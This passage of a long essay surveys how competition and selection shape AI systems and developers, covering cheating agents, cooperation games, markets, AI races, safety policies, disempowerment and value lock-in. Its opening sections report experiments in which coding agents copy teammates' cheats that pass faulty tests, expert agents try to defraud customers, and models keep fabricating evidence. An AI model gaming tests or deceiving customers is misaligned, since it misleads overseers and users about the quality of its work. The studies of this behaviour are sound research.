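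When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of each member's code, marked as accepted or rejected. In the first round, 33% cheated, although the record was still empty. The main cause was a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated.

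Seeing an accepted cheat had a larger effect:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. That may not hold for Claude models in general, since Vaid cites another experiment in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

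Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred other agents from copying it. When the record noted that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents copying the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who saw them went on to cheat. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat influences other agents partly by signalling that cheating is allowed and partly by showing them how to do it. No correct solution could pass the faulty test, so a teammate's cheat gave the others an example of code that passed.

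Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings. Once the cheat had been accepted into the record, however, 82% cheated despite a warning.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours, but none of it was labelled "accepted". The share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for other agents.

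This is imitation, since the models' weights never changed and nobody removed honest agents or made extra copies of cheating ones. The effect was also mostly short-lived. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated on it.

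Imitation could still lead to lasting change if a developer trained its next model on the team's accepted work. The cheating would then pass to later models through the training recipe. It is hard to judge from these experiments how often that would happen, because every task was a programming problem with a faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them.

### When cooperation spreads

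Good behaviour can spread between agents too. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an early experiment in which groups of 12 agents played a game where each recipient got double the units the giver gave up. The agents never met the same partner twice, but they could see how a new partner had treated others, so an agent could benefit from a reputation for generosity. After 12 rounds, the six agents with the most units survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the process continued for ten generations.

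Cooperation increased in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those three runs began with average donations of at least 50%, while the other two began at 44% and 47%, so small initial differences may have determined the outcome. GPT-4o agents became less generous in all five runs. Results with Gemini 1.5 Flash varied, and cooperation collapsed in some promising runs.

Selection was at work here, since only the richest agents survived, but it may not have caused the differences between models. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out that this bias in how behaviour was passed on caused the trends.

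In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by calculating the effect of selection on models that stay the same. They had six models play four games in which each player gains by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate. They then simulated a population over 1,000 steps in which models that earn more become more common. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the population achieved, from 0% if everyone is selfish to 100% if everyone cooperates.

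| Rules of the game | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| One round, no further rules | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| A mediator that agents can let choose for them | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts that pay agents for particular actions | 80% | 100% |

The same selection process made selfishness more common under the plain rules and nearly eliminated it under the others. GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated about half the time in most of the plain games, lost out to more selfish models in those games. In the repeated versions, each game had an 80% chance of continuing after each round. In one of the games, a player who cooperates gives up one unit and the partner gains two, so direct reciprocity needs only a 50% chance of another round.

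Reputation worked much less well. When agents changed partners every round and could see each other's past behaviour, they achieved only 23% to 32% of the possible gain. They cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. Tewolde and colleagues could not calculate the effect of selection in this setting. The results weaken the hope that indirect reciprocity would protect people with little to offer AI systems.

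When agents imitate successful peers, large groups can end up worse off. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis and Leibo (2026) had models write strategies for games about shared resources, then simulated agents copying the strategies that earned more. This copying acted as selection on the strategies. In larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and everyone did poorly.

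More cooperation among AI agents isn't always good for people. Vallinder and Hughes warn that agents representing different firms could cooperate to manipulate prices. The contracts and mediators in the games served only the players, and customers outside the games had no say in them.

### Markets that reward accuracy

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest demonstration that a market can make AI agents more reliable. Twenty agents answered difficult arithmetic problems for 25 rounds, earning 100 units of currency for each answer. All of them used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers took the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents, had Claude rewrite it, and gave the new version to a replacement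 agent.

In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 units for each wrong answer. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%, and the prompts came to include advice such as "Double-check your calculations". In a second market, there was no fine for wrong answers, but agents paid one unit for each token they wrote. Accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Agents that worked step by step used more tokens and went bankrupt. The agents that survived had prompts like "You are a silent calculator". In eight of this market's ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

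Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version without money, in which they removed and copied agents at random. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. The increase could be due to chance, but it may mean that Claude's rewriting favours careful prompts even without selection. Accuracy in the market with fines still ended significantly higher, so selection explains some of the improvement there. In the market that charged for tokens, selection favoured less careful prompts strongly enough to outweigh any such tendency.

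The agents never learned the rules of the market or how well they were doing, so they could not have planned any of this. Accuracy fell in the second market because it depended on tokens, which were expensive, and not because anyone set out to reward wrong answers. The same could happen to real AI services, since most charge for tokens or limit their use, although customers who notice bad answers can leave. The researchers did not test a market that charged for both tokens and errors.

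The fines worked because the market caught every error. An agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even, because its average fine then equalled its pay. If the market had caught only one error in five, an agent that got every answer wrong would have broken even. Arithmetic is easy to check, but customers often can't tell whether a lawyer's advice or a mechanic's repair was good, even afterwards.

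*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated markets where experts know more than their customers, with AI agents in both roles. Over 16 rounds, most customers learned to buy when prices were low but ignored the incentive that prices gave experts to cheat them. The experts kept trying to defraud customers unless the researchers had given the experts an explicit concern for others. Letting customers see an expert's reputation had mixed effects on honesty.

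## How competition acts on developers and institutions

AI developers can be in the same position as the agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' second market, where careful work cost more than it earned. A laboratory that spends three extra months testing a model may lose customers and staff to one that doesn't, so competition can make an AI system less safe before anyone has used it.

### Racing to the precipice

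How careful a developer can be depends on how close its rivals are and how much it minds losing to them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this mathematically as a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a fixed capability $c$ and chooses a level of safety $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is $c - s$, so every precaution slows it down. The team with the highest score builds its system first, and that system works with probability $s$ or causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

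A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the second team can let it win, which is worth $(1-e)s$. Alternatively, the second team can cut its own safety to just under $s - \Delta$ and win, which is worth just under $s - \Delta$. It has no reason to overtake if

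$$(1-e)s \ge s - \Delta, \quad\text{or}\quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

With full enmity, the leader can therefore set its safety level no higher than its lead. A lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.1 means a 90% chance. If enmity were 0.5, the same leads would allow safety levels of 0.6 and 0.2, which would lower the chances of disaster to 40% and 80%.

This competition can be negative-sum. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, the race is worth 0.6 to the leader and 0.3 to the second team. If both took every precaution, the leader would still win, and the outcome would be worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the second team. But the second team could then cut its safety to just under 0.7 and win, which would be worth more to it than 0.5. Both teams would prefer the safe outcome to the race, but neither can rely on the other to keep taking every precaution.

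The danger also depends on how many teams compete and what they know. The table applies the paper's formulas to teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
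| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, so in this example capability can matter more than recklessness. If capabilities ranged only from 0 to 1, two fully hostile teams that knew each other's capabilities would face a 67% chance of disaster instead of 42%. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) interprets the range as how hard powerful AI is to build relative to how hard it is to make safe.

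Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

Information about rivals' progress also tends to increase the danger. A leader that can see a rival just behind will lose unless it cuts corners on safety. A team that doesn't know where it stands has less reason to do so, because it might have won without taking the risk.

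Secrecy doesn't necessarily make a real race safer. Armstrong and colleagues point out that it can hinder trust and agreements. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models an ongoing race in which rivals see a firm's progress only after it releases a product. The longer progress stays hidden, the larger the lead a firm can build before rivals respond, and the more tempting it is to break an agreement to go slowly. Racing may also create secrecy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race between states would limit public debate about the risks and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

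### Does safety always cost speed?

The model's most questionable assumption is that every precaution slows a team down. A commenter on the paper in the forum discussion *AI arms race* suggested that systems would need some safety to be effective in the real world. For example, a coding agent that deletes customers' files is both dangerous and hard to sell. OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*, likewise states that reducing risk generally doesn't require reducing capability.

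The risk in the model can fall sharply if the first half of all precautions put a team at no competitive disadvantage, so that even a reckless team takes them. With full enmity and a lead of 0.1, the leader could then maintain a safety level of 0.6 instead of 0.1 without falling behind, and the chance of disaster would fall from 90% to 40%. Competition would still discourage the other half of the precautions.

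Some safety precautions are expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. A rival that skipped such monitoring could put the savings into training or lower prices.

Other simplifications make the model too optimistic. In the model, only the winner's safety matters, but in reality several developers may release dangerous systems. The model also leaves out the time safety research takes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI progress is twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI systems for safety work before the next one replaces it. A race can therefore reduce safety even if no team drops a precaution it knows how to take.

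People seem to respond to races much as the model predicts. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants considered their opponent's previous choice when choosing between safe and unsafe development, and were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind. Similarly, in the version of the model where each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams choose less safety. But the experiment, like the model, made unsafe development faster, so it can't show how often real developers have to choose between safety and speed.

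Even if safety does slow development, racing isn't always in a competitor's interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models rival countries that can either pause or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. It assumes that safety reduces capability and that the losing country may become subordinate to the winner. Under these assumptions, a moratorium can still be in a country's own interest if the catastrophe would be bad enough.

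### Safety promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic both have provisions about competitors in their safety policies. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

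The last condition makes this clause safer than the behaviour in the precipice model, where the second team tries to undercut the leader. If every developer followed OpenAI's rule, standards could fall towards those of the least careful developer, but no one would go below them. But the rule doesn't stop a developer without such a policy from lowering the minimum standard. OpenAI (2026) still called the framework its foundation in May 2026, but by August the company was rewriting it, as Constantin reported.

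In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its original policy, which set out the protections that each level of capability would require. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the original policy also included a commitment to pause development. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

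The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July explains the reasoning. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation hasn't arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for, so it was responding to competition it expected when it dropped the promise.

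The current policy commits Anthropic to delaying a highly capable model in two situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a significant lead | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, for as long as it believes it still has that lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | To delay as needed until its own measures are at least as good |

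The first promise resembles the precipice model, in which a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. Neither promise covers a close race against careless rivals, which is the most dangerous case in the model. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but doesn't commit to it. If it justifies going ahead largely by the risks that other developers already create, its board and an independent trust must approve the decision.

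Critics see the change as a broken promise. In the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company in advance. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments". Anthropic's argument has some merit, since a pause by one developer may achieve little. But it also suits a company that wants to keep selling new models, and a promise that can be dropped under competitive pressure protects least when that pressure is strongest.

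Developers have sometimes kept up their precautions even after weakening their promises. Both companies delayed some of their most advanced work in late 2026, and OpenAI said that its own pause had hurt its competitive position, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026). OpenAI also argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of each advanced reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

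### When rivals copy safety measures

Competition can also raise standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how Anthropic, which he runs, tries to start a "Race to the Top". When new employees say they joined because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

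He concedes that the race to the bottom is also real, and that his strategy involves a dilemma, because leading the field gives a company more influence over its rivals but also speeds the field up. He has a strong interest in defending the strategy, and the essay's description of the recruits doesn't name the practices that other companies copied.

Safety measures have spread in some documented cases. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic's responsible scaling policy helped prompt OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own safety frameworks, and California and New York later put the idea into law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says it draws on the idea of responsible scaling policies, but credits the evaluation organisation METR with introducing it. This suggests developers learned from an outside group as well as from each other.

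Something similar happened with embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. In autumn 2026, Anthropic committed to having them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in November with METR and three other organisations. Rivalry may have contributed, but the White House had called for similar steps, so OpenAI might have acted without Anthropic's example.

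Recruits and customers can reward a company only for what they can see. They can find out whether it admits outside evaluators, but they can't easily find out whether it ignores the evaluators' advice or cuts a week from an internal test. The race to the top is therefore likely to work better for public commitments than for the hidden work that makes them effective. It also does little to spread precautions that would cost a company more to match than its reputation is worth.

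### When institutions no longer need people

Competition could harm people even if every AI system worked exactly as its owner intended. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions depend on people's work and thinking. This dependence is easy to overlook because institutions have never been without it. Even regimes that committed atrocities needed human workers, which gave people some influence over them.

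In the United States, about 70% of national income goes to consumer spending, and about 60% of national income is paid to labour. Businesses supply the coffee people like because people have money to spend, and people have that money mainly because businesses need their work. If AI systems replaced most workers, businesses would have less reason to produce what those workers wanted.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms to rely on AI instead of people. An employer can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing it uses, run it day and night, and avoid many of the taxes and rules that come with human staff. A firm that insists on human oversight may be too slow to compete. People also have less reason to train for jobs that AI may soon do, which makes replacing them even more attractive. In evolutionary terms, reliance on AI is the trait that spreads among firms, even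 if no manager wants people to lose influence.

Governments could change in a similar way. A state that depends mainly on taxing AI companies rather than people's work would have less incentive to give citizens a say. Voters might ask the state to protect their jobs, but companies that had grown rich from AI could use their money to influence policy and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think the process would be hard to stop because people could lose power over several institutions at once.

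Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Relative disempowerment would occur if, for example, an economy grew tenfold while labour's share fell from 60% to 12%. Total wages would double, so people might feel richer, but the share of the economy that responds to their wages would fall by four-fifths. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until even basic needs become unaffordable. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

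### Objections to gradual disempowerment

People can have money and power without working. Pensioners vote and spend, and people could own shares in AI companies or receive a basic income. Kulveit and colleagues accept that such arrangements could keep people comfortable, but they don't accept that people would still direct the economy. Their argument is strongest for rights protected only by the usefulness of the people who hold them. Norway stayed democratic after it began earning large sums from oil. But it was already a democracy, and it still needed citizens to staff its hospitals and army, so we can't infer from its history how a state would treat people it didn't need at all.

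*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Mass unemployment caused by AI could reduce the sales that pay for AI development, or lead voters to restrict AI while they still can. This makes a smooth decline in human influence less likely, but a crisis would restore that influence only if people still had enough power to change course. Companies might also replace the lost sales with other customers, including businesses run largely by AI systems.

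Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions isn't enough, even if loyal systems might warn people what was happening. If a hundred firms ask their AI advisers whether to replace their staff, each adviser may correctly say that its own firm would gain, even though all the firms would lose customers if everyone did it. A good adviser could point out the problem, but the firms would still need a way to act together.

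How fast this happens depends on how strongly institutions compete. A restaurant that ignores its rivals may close within a year, but a state can make choices that put it at a disadvantage and still last for generations. There are also few states, and most changes in how they govern come from their own decisions and from copying one another, not from states disappearing. Selection among states is therefore weaker than among firms, which gives governments more freedom to keep people in important roles. But governments can lose that freedom when they fear a rival. One might hand military decisions to AI, for example, because it expects its enemy to do the same.

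## How quickly AI systems change and how slowly human values form

Even a government that wants to keep people in important roles may act too late, because AI systems change faster than laws do. New systems appear every few months, while laws take years to pass and social norms can take longer to settle. AI systems also go through many generations in one human generation, so selection has more rounds to act on them. Training can push a system towards a target in days, but people may need decades of argument to decide whether the target was a good one.

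### How fast a trait can spread

Suppose 1% of AI systems carry a variant that spreads 10% faster per generation than its rival. There is one carrier for every 99 other systems, and this ratio grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. By the time carriers make up 99% of the population, the ratio has grown 9,801-fold. The number of generations this takes is

$$n = \frac{\ln 9801}{\ln 1.1} \approx 96$$

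The time it takes in years depends on how long a generation lasts:

| Length of a generation | Time to go from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|
| 25 years (people) | About 2,400 years |
| 1 year | 96 years |
| 3 months | 24 years |
| 1 week | Under 2 years |

In Lo and Zhao's model of human and AI coexistence, an AI generation is one cycle of training and deployment. It lasts three months to a year, so 25 to 120 AI generations pass in one human generation. The variant would grow from 1% to about 10% of the population in 25 generations, and to 99.9% in 120. Some cycles are already shorter than three months. Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

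Selection can be slow even when generations are short. Lo and Zhao simulated a population in which people stop restricting selfish AI systems but still give some extra help to systems that benefit them. With 50 AI generations per human generation, the population typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human generations, to get close to its final state. Selection is this slow when the favoured type starts rare or has only a small advantage.

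Slow change can also be misleading. In those simulations, at least 87% of AI behaviour still benefited people, on average, during the first human generation. In one case, though, the share was falling toward 20%, less than the human population needed to sustain itself in the model.

Helpful behaviour can disappear much faster if people stop rewarding it. Suppose helping people reduces an AI system's growth by 5%, people treat all systems alike, and failures that hit a whole lineage are rare. After 50 AI generations, the ratio of helpful to selfish systems falls to $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%, of its starting value. If the population began evenly split, only 7% of systems would be helpful within one human generation.

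### Where human values come from

Genetic evolution is the slowest source of human values. Francis Heylighen describes it in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, using the psychologist Donald Campbell's idea of a "vicarious selector", an internal mechanism that stands in for natural selection. A distaste for bitterness, for example, makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the poison kills it. These mechanisms can fail, since some poisonous fruit is sweet, but natural selection removes animals that make the same mistake too often. Mechanisms that evolved later help animals avoid harm sooner. An animal that feels pain can pull back from a thorn bush, while one that remembers the pain can walk round it.

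People learn beliefs, moral concepts and social norms from one another, so a norm can spread within a lifetime without any change in genes. But people seem to do much of this learning early. *Political Attitudes Develop Independently of Personality Traits* compared people's social attitudes at two points in time and found that they were more stable in adults than in adolescents. The stability coefficient, which would be 1 if nobody's position relative to others had changed, was 0.82 for adults and 0.52 for adolescents.

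Surveys that question the same people repeatedly can show whether adults change their minds for good. The General Social Survey interviewed groups of Americans three times, about two years apart. If people durably change their views, their second answer should predict their third better than their first does. If their answers only fluctuate around a settled view, the first and second should predict the third equally well.

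The sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey applied this test to 183 questions. About 40% showed no sign of durable change, and most of the rest showed only weak signs. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, then used a different statistical method on 536 sets of answers to the same questions. Settled views fitted the data better in 71% of cases and lasting change in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Only three questions showed lasting change in every group surveyed, and they were about habits or possessions rather than beliefs (reading a newspaper, going to bars and having a gun at home).

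Each group was in the survey for only about four years, so these results don't rule out slower changes of mind. Even so, societies' values seem to change largely through cohort replacement, as older people die and younger people who grew up in different conditions take their place. If adult life lasts about 60 years, replacing half of all adults takes roughly 30 years.

*Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* (Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey, 2024) examines answers to 56 survey questions in eight countries between 1981 and 2020. It compares how much of the variation in answers two models can explain, one using only people's year of birth and the other also allowing each cohort's views to change over time. On topics that people find hard to discuss, year of birth accounted for most of the variation that either model could explain. This may be because people who avoid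 a topic seldom hear anything that might change their minds.

Attitudes to homosexuality are the main exception. They changed more consistently across the eight countries than any other attitude in the study, and many adults changed their minds. In the United States, support for same-sex marriage in Gallup's polls rose from 27% in 1996 to 70% in 2021. New cohorts would have replaced only about 40% of adults in that time, so replacement alone could explain the rise only if nearly everyone who came of age was in favour and nearly everyone who died had been against. Human values can therefore change a great deal within 25 years, but 100 AI generations of three months each would fit into the same period.

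### Laws and moral reflection

Lawmakers act faster than one generation replaces another, but they still struggle to keep up with AI. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, and they had to add rules for general-purpose models. The Act entered into force in August 2024.

AI capabilities are now growing quickly enough to make such delays harmful. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026)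 allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, although the time horizons themselves were less certain.

This doubling time measures what models can do, so it can't replace generation length in calculating how fast a trait such as honesty spreads. A more capable model may be more or less honest than its predecessor. The doubling time is more relevant to rules based on capability. A rule that applies only to models able to do a day's work unaided could soon cover nearly every new model, whereas a ban on deceiving customers doesn't go out of date in the same way.

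Capabilities have grown fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR found that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. For now, AI helps people pursue a goal more than it helps them think about which goal to pursue. That may change, since Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

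### Whether speed is dangerous in itself

How quickly AI systems change doesn't determine which traits spread. A variant that spreads 10% faster because it gives honest advice takes the same 96 generations as one that spreads 10% faster because it flatters. Similarly, in Lo and Zhao's model of agent-directed evolution, faster search did harm only when the evaluator had the wrong target.

Short generations are a problem mainly if people correct AI systems less often than the systems reproduce. In the earlier example, flatterers with a 20% advantage settled at 40% of the population when developers corrected a tenth of them every generation. With twelve generations a year and only one such correction a year, the flatterers' share, measured just after each correction, would settle at 89%. To hold it at 40%, developers would have to correct either 53% of the flatterers once a year or a tenth of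 them every generation.

Developers can sometimes correct a system quickly. OpenAI was able to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update within days because people noticed the flattery and one company controlled the model. Neither condition would hold for a subtle fault in an open model that thousands of people had copied. Slowing development would give people more time to find such faults, but they would still have to look for them.

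Human values change slowly, which can even help developers, because a stable target is easier to aim at. People's dislike of being lied to, for example, is unlikely to change before the next model comes out. Slowness is more of a problem for questions that AI itself creates, because most adults formed their moral views before anyone had to answer them. One such question is whether a company may sell a grieving family a chatbot that imitates a dead relative.

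AI systems also don't have to acquire values as slowly as people did. Heylighen argues that language models absorb human values along with knowledge, because they learn from billions of texts that people wrote. He calls the result "acquired preferences" rather than inherent values, and thinks the real challenge is getting models to apply the ethical values they have learned.

This is a good reason to doubt that an AI system must start out ignorant of what people care about. But a system can recognise a value without acting on it. The models trained as Old Bailey prosecutors, for example, kept fabricating evidence even when they had learned to spot made-up evidence. Competition can widen this gap between knowledge and behaviour, because buyers reward what a system does rather than what it knows about ethics.

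### How AI could freeze present values

Text records the values people held when they wrote it, so AI systems that learn from it could slow moral change. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users, and then learn from what those users write next. Users may take a model's answer as independent confirmation of their views when it partly repeats what they wrote earlier. Developers make a similar mistake if they treat users' opinions as independent evidence when their model has already influenced those opinions.

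In the researchers' mathematical model, $n$ people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps making new observations and consults the AI system, which combines everyone's estimates. The system gives each person's estimate a weight of $\lambda_1$, and each person gives the system's estimate a weight of $\lambda_2$, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. The group never settles on the truth if

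$$n\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

Above this threshold, the repeated opinions outweigh the new observations, and the group grows more and more confident in a wrong answer. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. Some popular chatbots may still be below the threshold, because people tend to give each opinion less weight when it comes from a larger crowd. Fact-checking also helps, as does anything an AI system learns from sources other than its users. Many disagreements about values may have no correct answer, and the danger then is that alternatives disappear.

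The researchers next simulated 100 people who repeatedly consulted an authority on four contested topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The authority knew only what the simulated people believed. In every case, opinion became concentrated near one extreme. One small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, simulated both the people and the authority, and nobody received new evidence. Real opinion should therefore be harder to shift.

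Their evidence from real users is mixed. They analysed 837,989 conversations with ChatGPT models from a public data set covering about a year, and measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. It turned downward after each of the three model updates they studied. Among the most active users, all six measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

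Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. Users may also have changed what they used the chatbot for without changing what they believed. A stronger test would be to randomly assign people to different chatbots and follow their views over time.

If the loop is real, it could weaken cohort replacement, because young people would learn from systems trained on their elders' writing. If Americans had started consulting such a system in 1996, when about a quarter of them supported same-sex marriage, it might have favoured the majority's view and delayed the later rise in support. It might also have introduced people to arguments they would never have heard from their neighbours. The outcome would have depended partly on whether its developers rewarded it for agreeing with users or for explaining several views well.

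### Whether evolved values deserve preserving

Freezing present values would do less harm if those values were right. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) consider a reason to think some are not. Suppose you believe baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you have lost your reason for holding it. In evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection plays the role of the pill. It favoured values that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct.

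Heylighen's account supports the first half of this argument. If a taste for sweetness is a stand-in for fitness, loyalty to one's own group may be too. Philosophers have used such arguments against particular values, including selfishness, the desire for retribution and the belief that humans matter more than other animals. Others have argued that evolution undermines moral beliefs in general.

The broadest version of the argument would leave developers with no values to give an AI system. They couldn't avoid the problem by telling the system to follow whichever moral theory is true, because that choice is also a value judgement. Dale and Saad think arguments this broad are the least plausible kind, since it may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up most of what one believes.

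One reply is that morality depends on human attitudes, as etiquette does, and nobody thinks table manners are mistaken because they could have developed differently. But most people also believe that societies can be wrong about morality and can improve, which is hard to explain if present attitudes determine what is right. A person might also give up a value after learning where it came from, so the value's origin could still be a reason to reject it by that person's own standards.

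Even if these arguments are unsound, a capable system may come across one and change its behaviour. Dale and Saad doubt that developers could prevent this by removing the arguments from training data, since a capable system could find them online or work them out. Responding badly to a debunking argument could make a safe system dangerous, and even a correct response wouldn't make a dangerous one safe. They therefore conclude that AI systems should err towards changing their values too little, provided that people can correct them later.

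Dale and Saad propose a "parliament" of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. They suggest testing the idea with three copies of GPT-4. One would be a utilitarian, one would believe in duties that hold whatever the consequences, and one would follow common-sense morality. Researchers would give them invented evidence that people think early death is bad only because of an evolutionary accident. The three would then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person was imaginary. If the rules required unanimity, a single vote against would prevent the killing.

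Copies of the same model may share the same faults, so three votes could provide much less protection than they seem to. Dale and Saad also acknowledge that doing nothing isn't always safe, for example when driving on a motorway. A parliament that usually did nothing could help entrench present values unless people kept revising its membership. It would also be slower and more expensive than a single system, which matters if rivals act faster. Dale and Saad suggest training one AI system to predict the parliament's decisions and act on them. That would reduce the cost but could remove the protection of requiring several systems to agree.

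## Whether good values are at a disadvantage in competition

Dale and Saad's parliament would compete badly because its moral caution takes time and money. Other good values may have the same drawback. Even if developers could give an AI system any values they liked at no extra cost, and could be sure that it had them, systems that care about people might still lose to systems that care only about growing.

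### Bostrom's two scenarios

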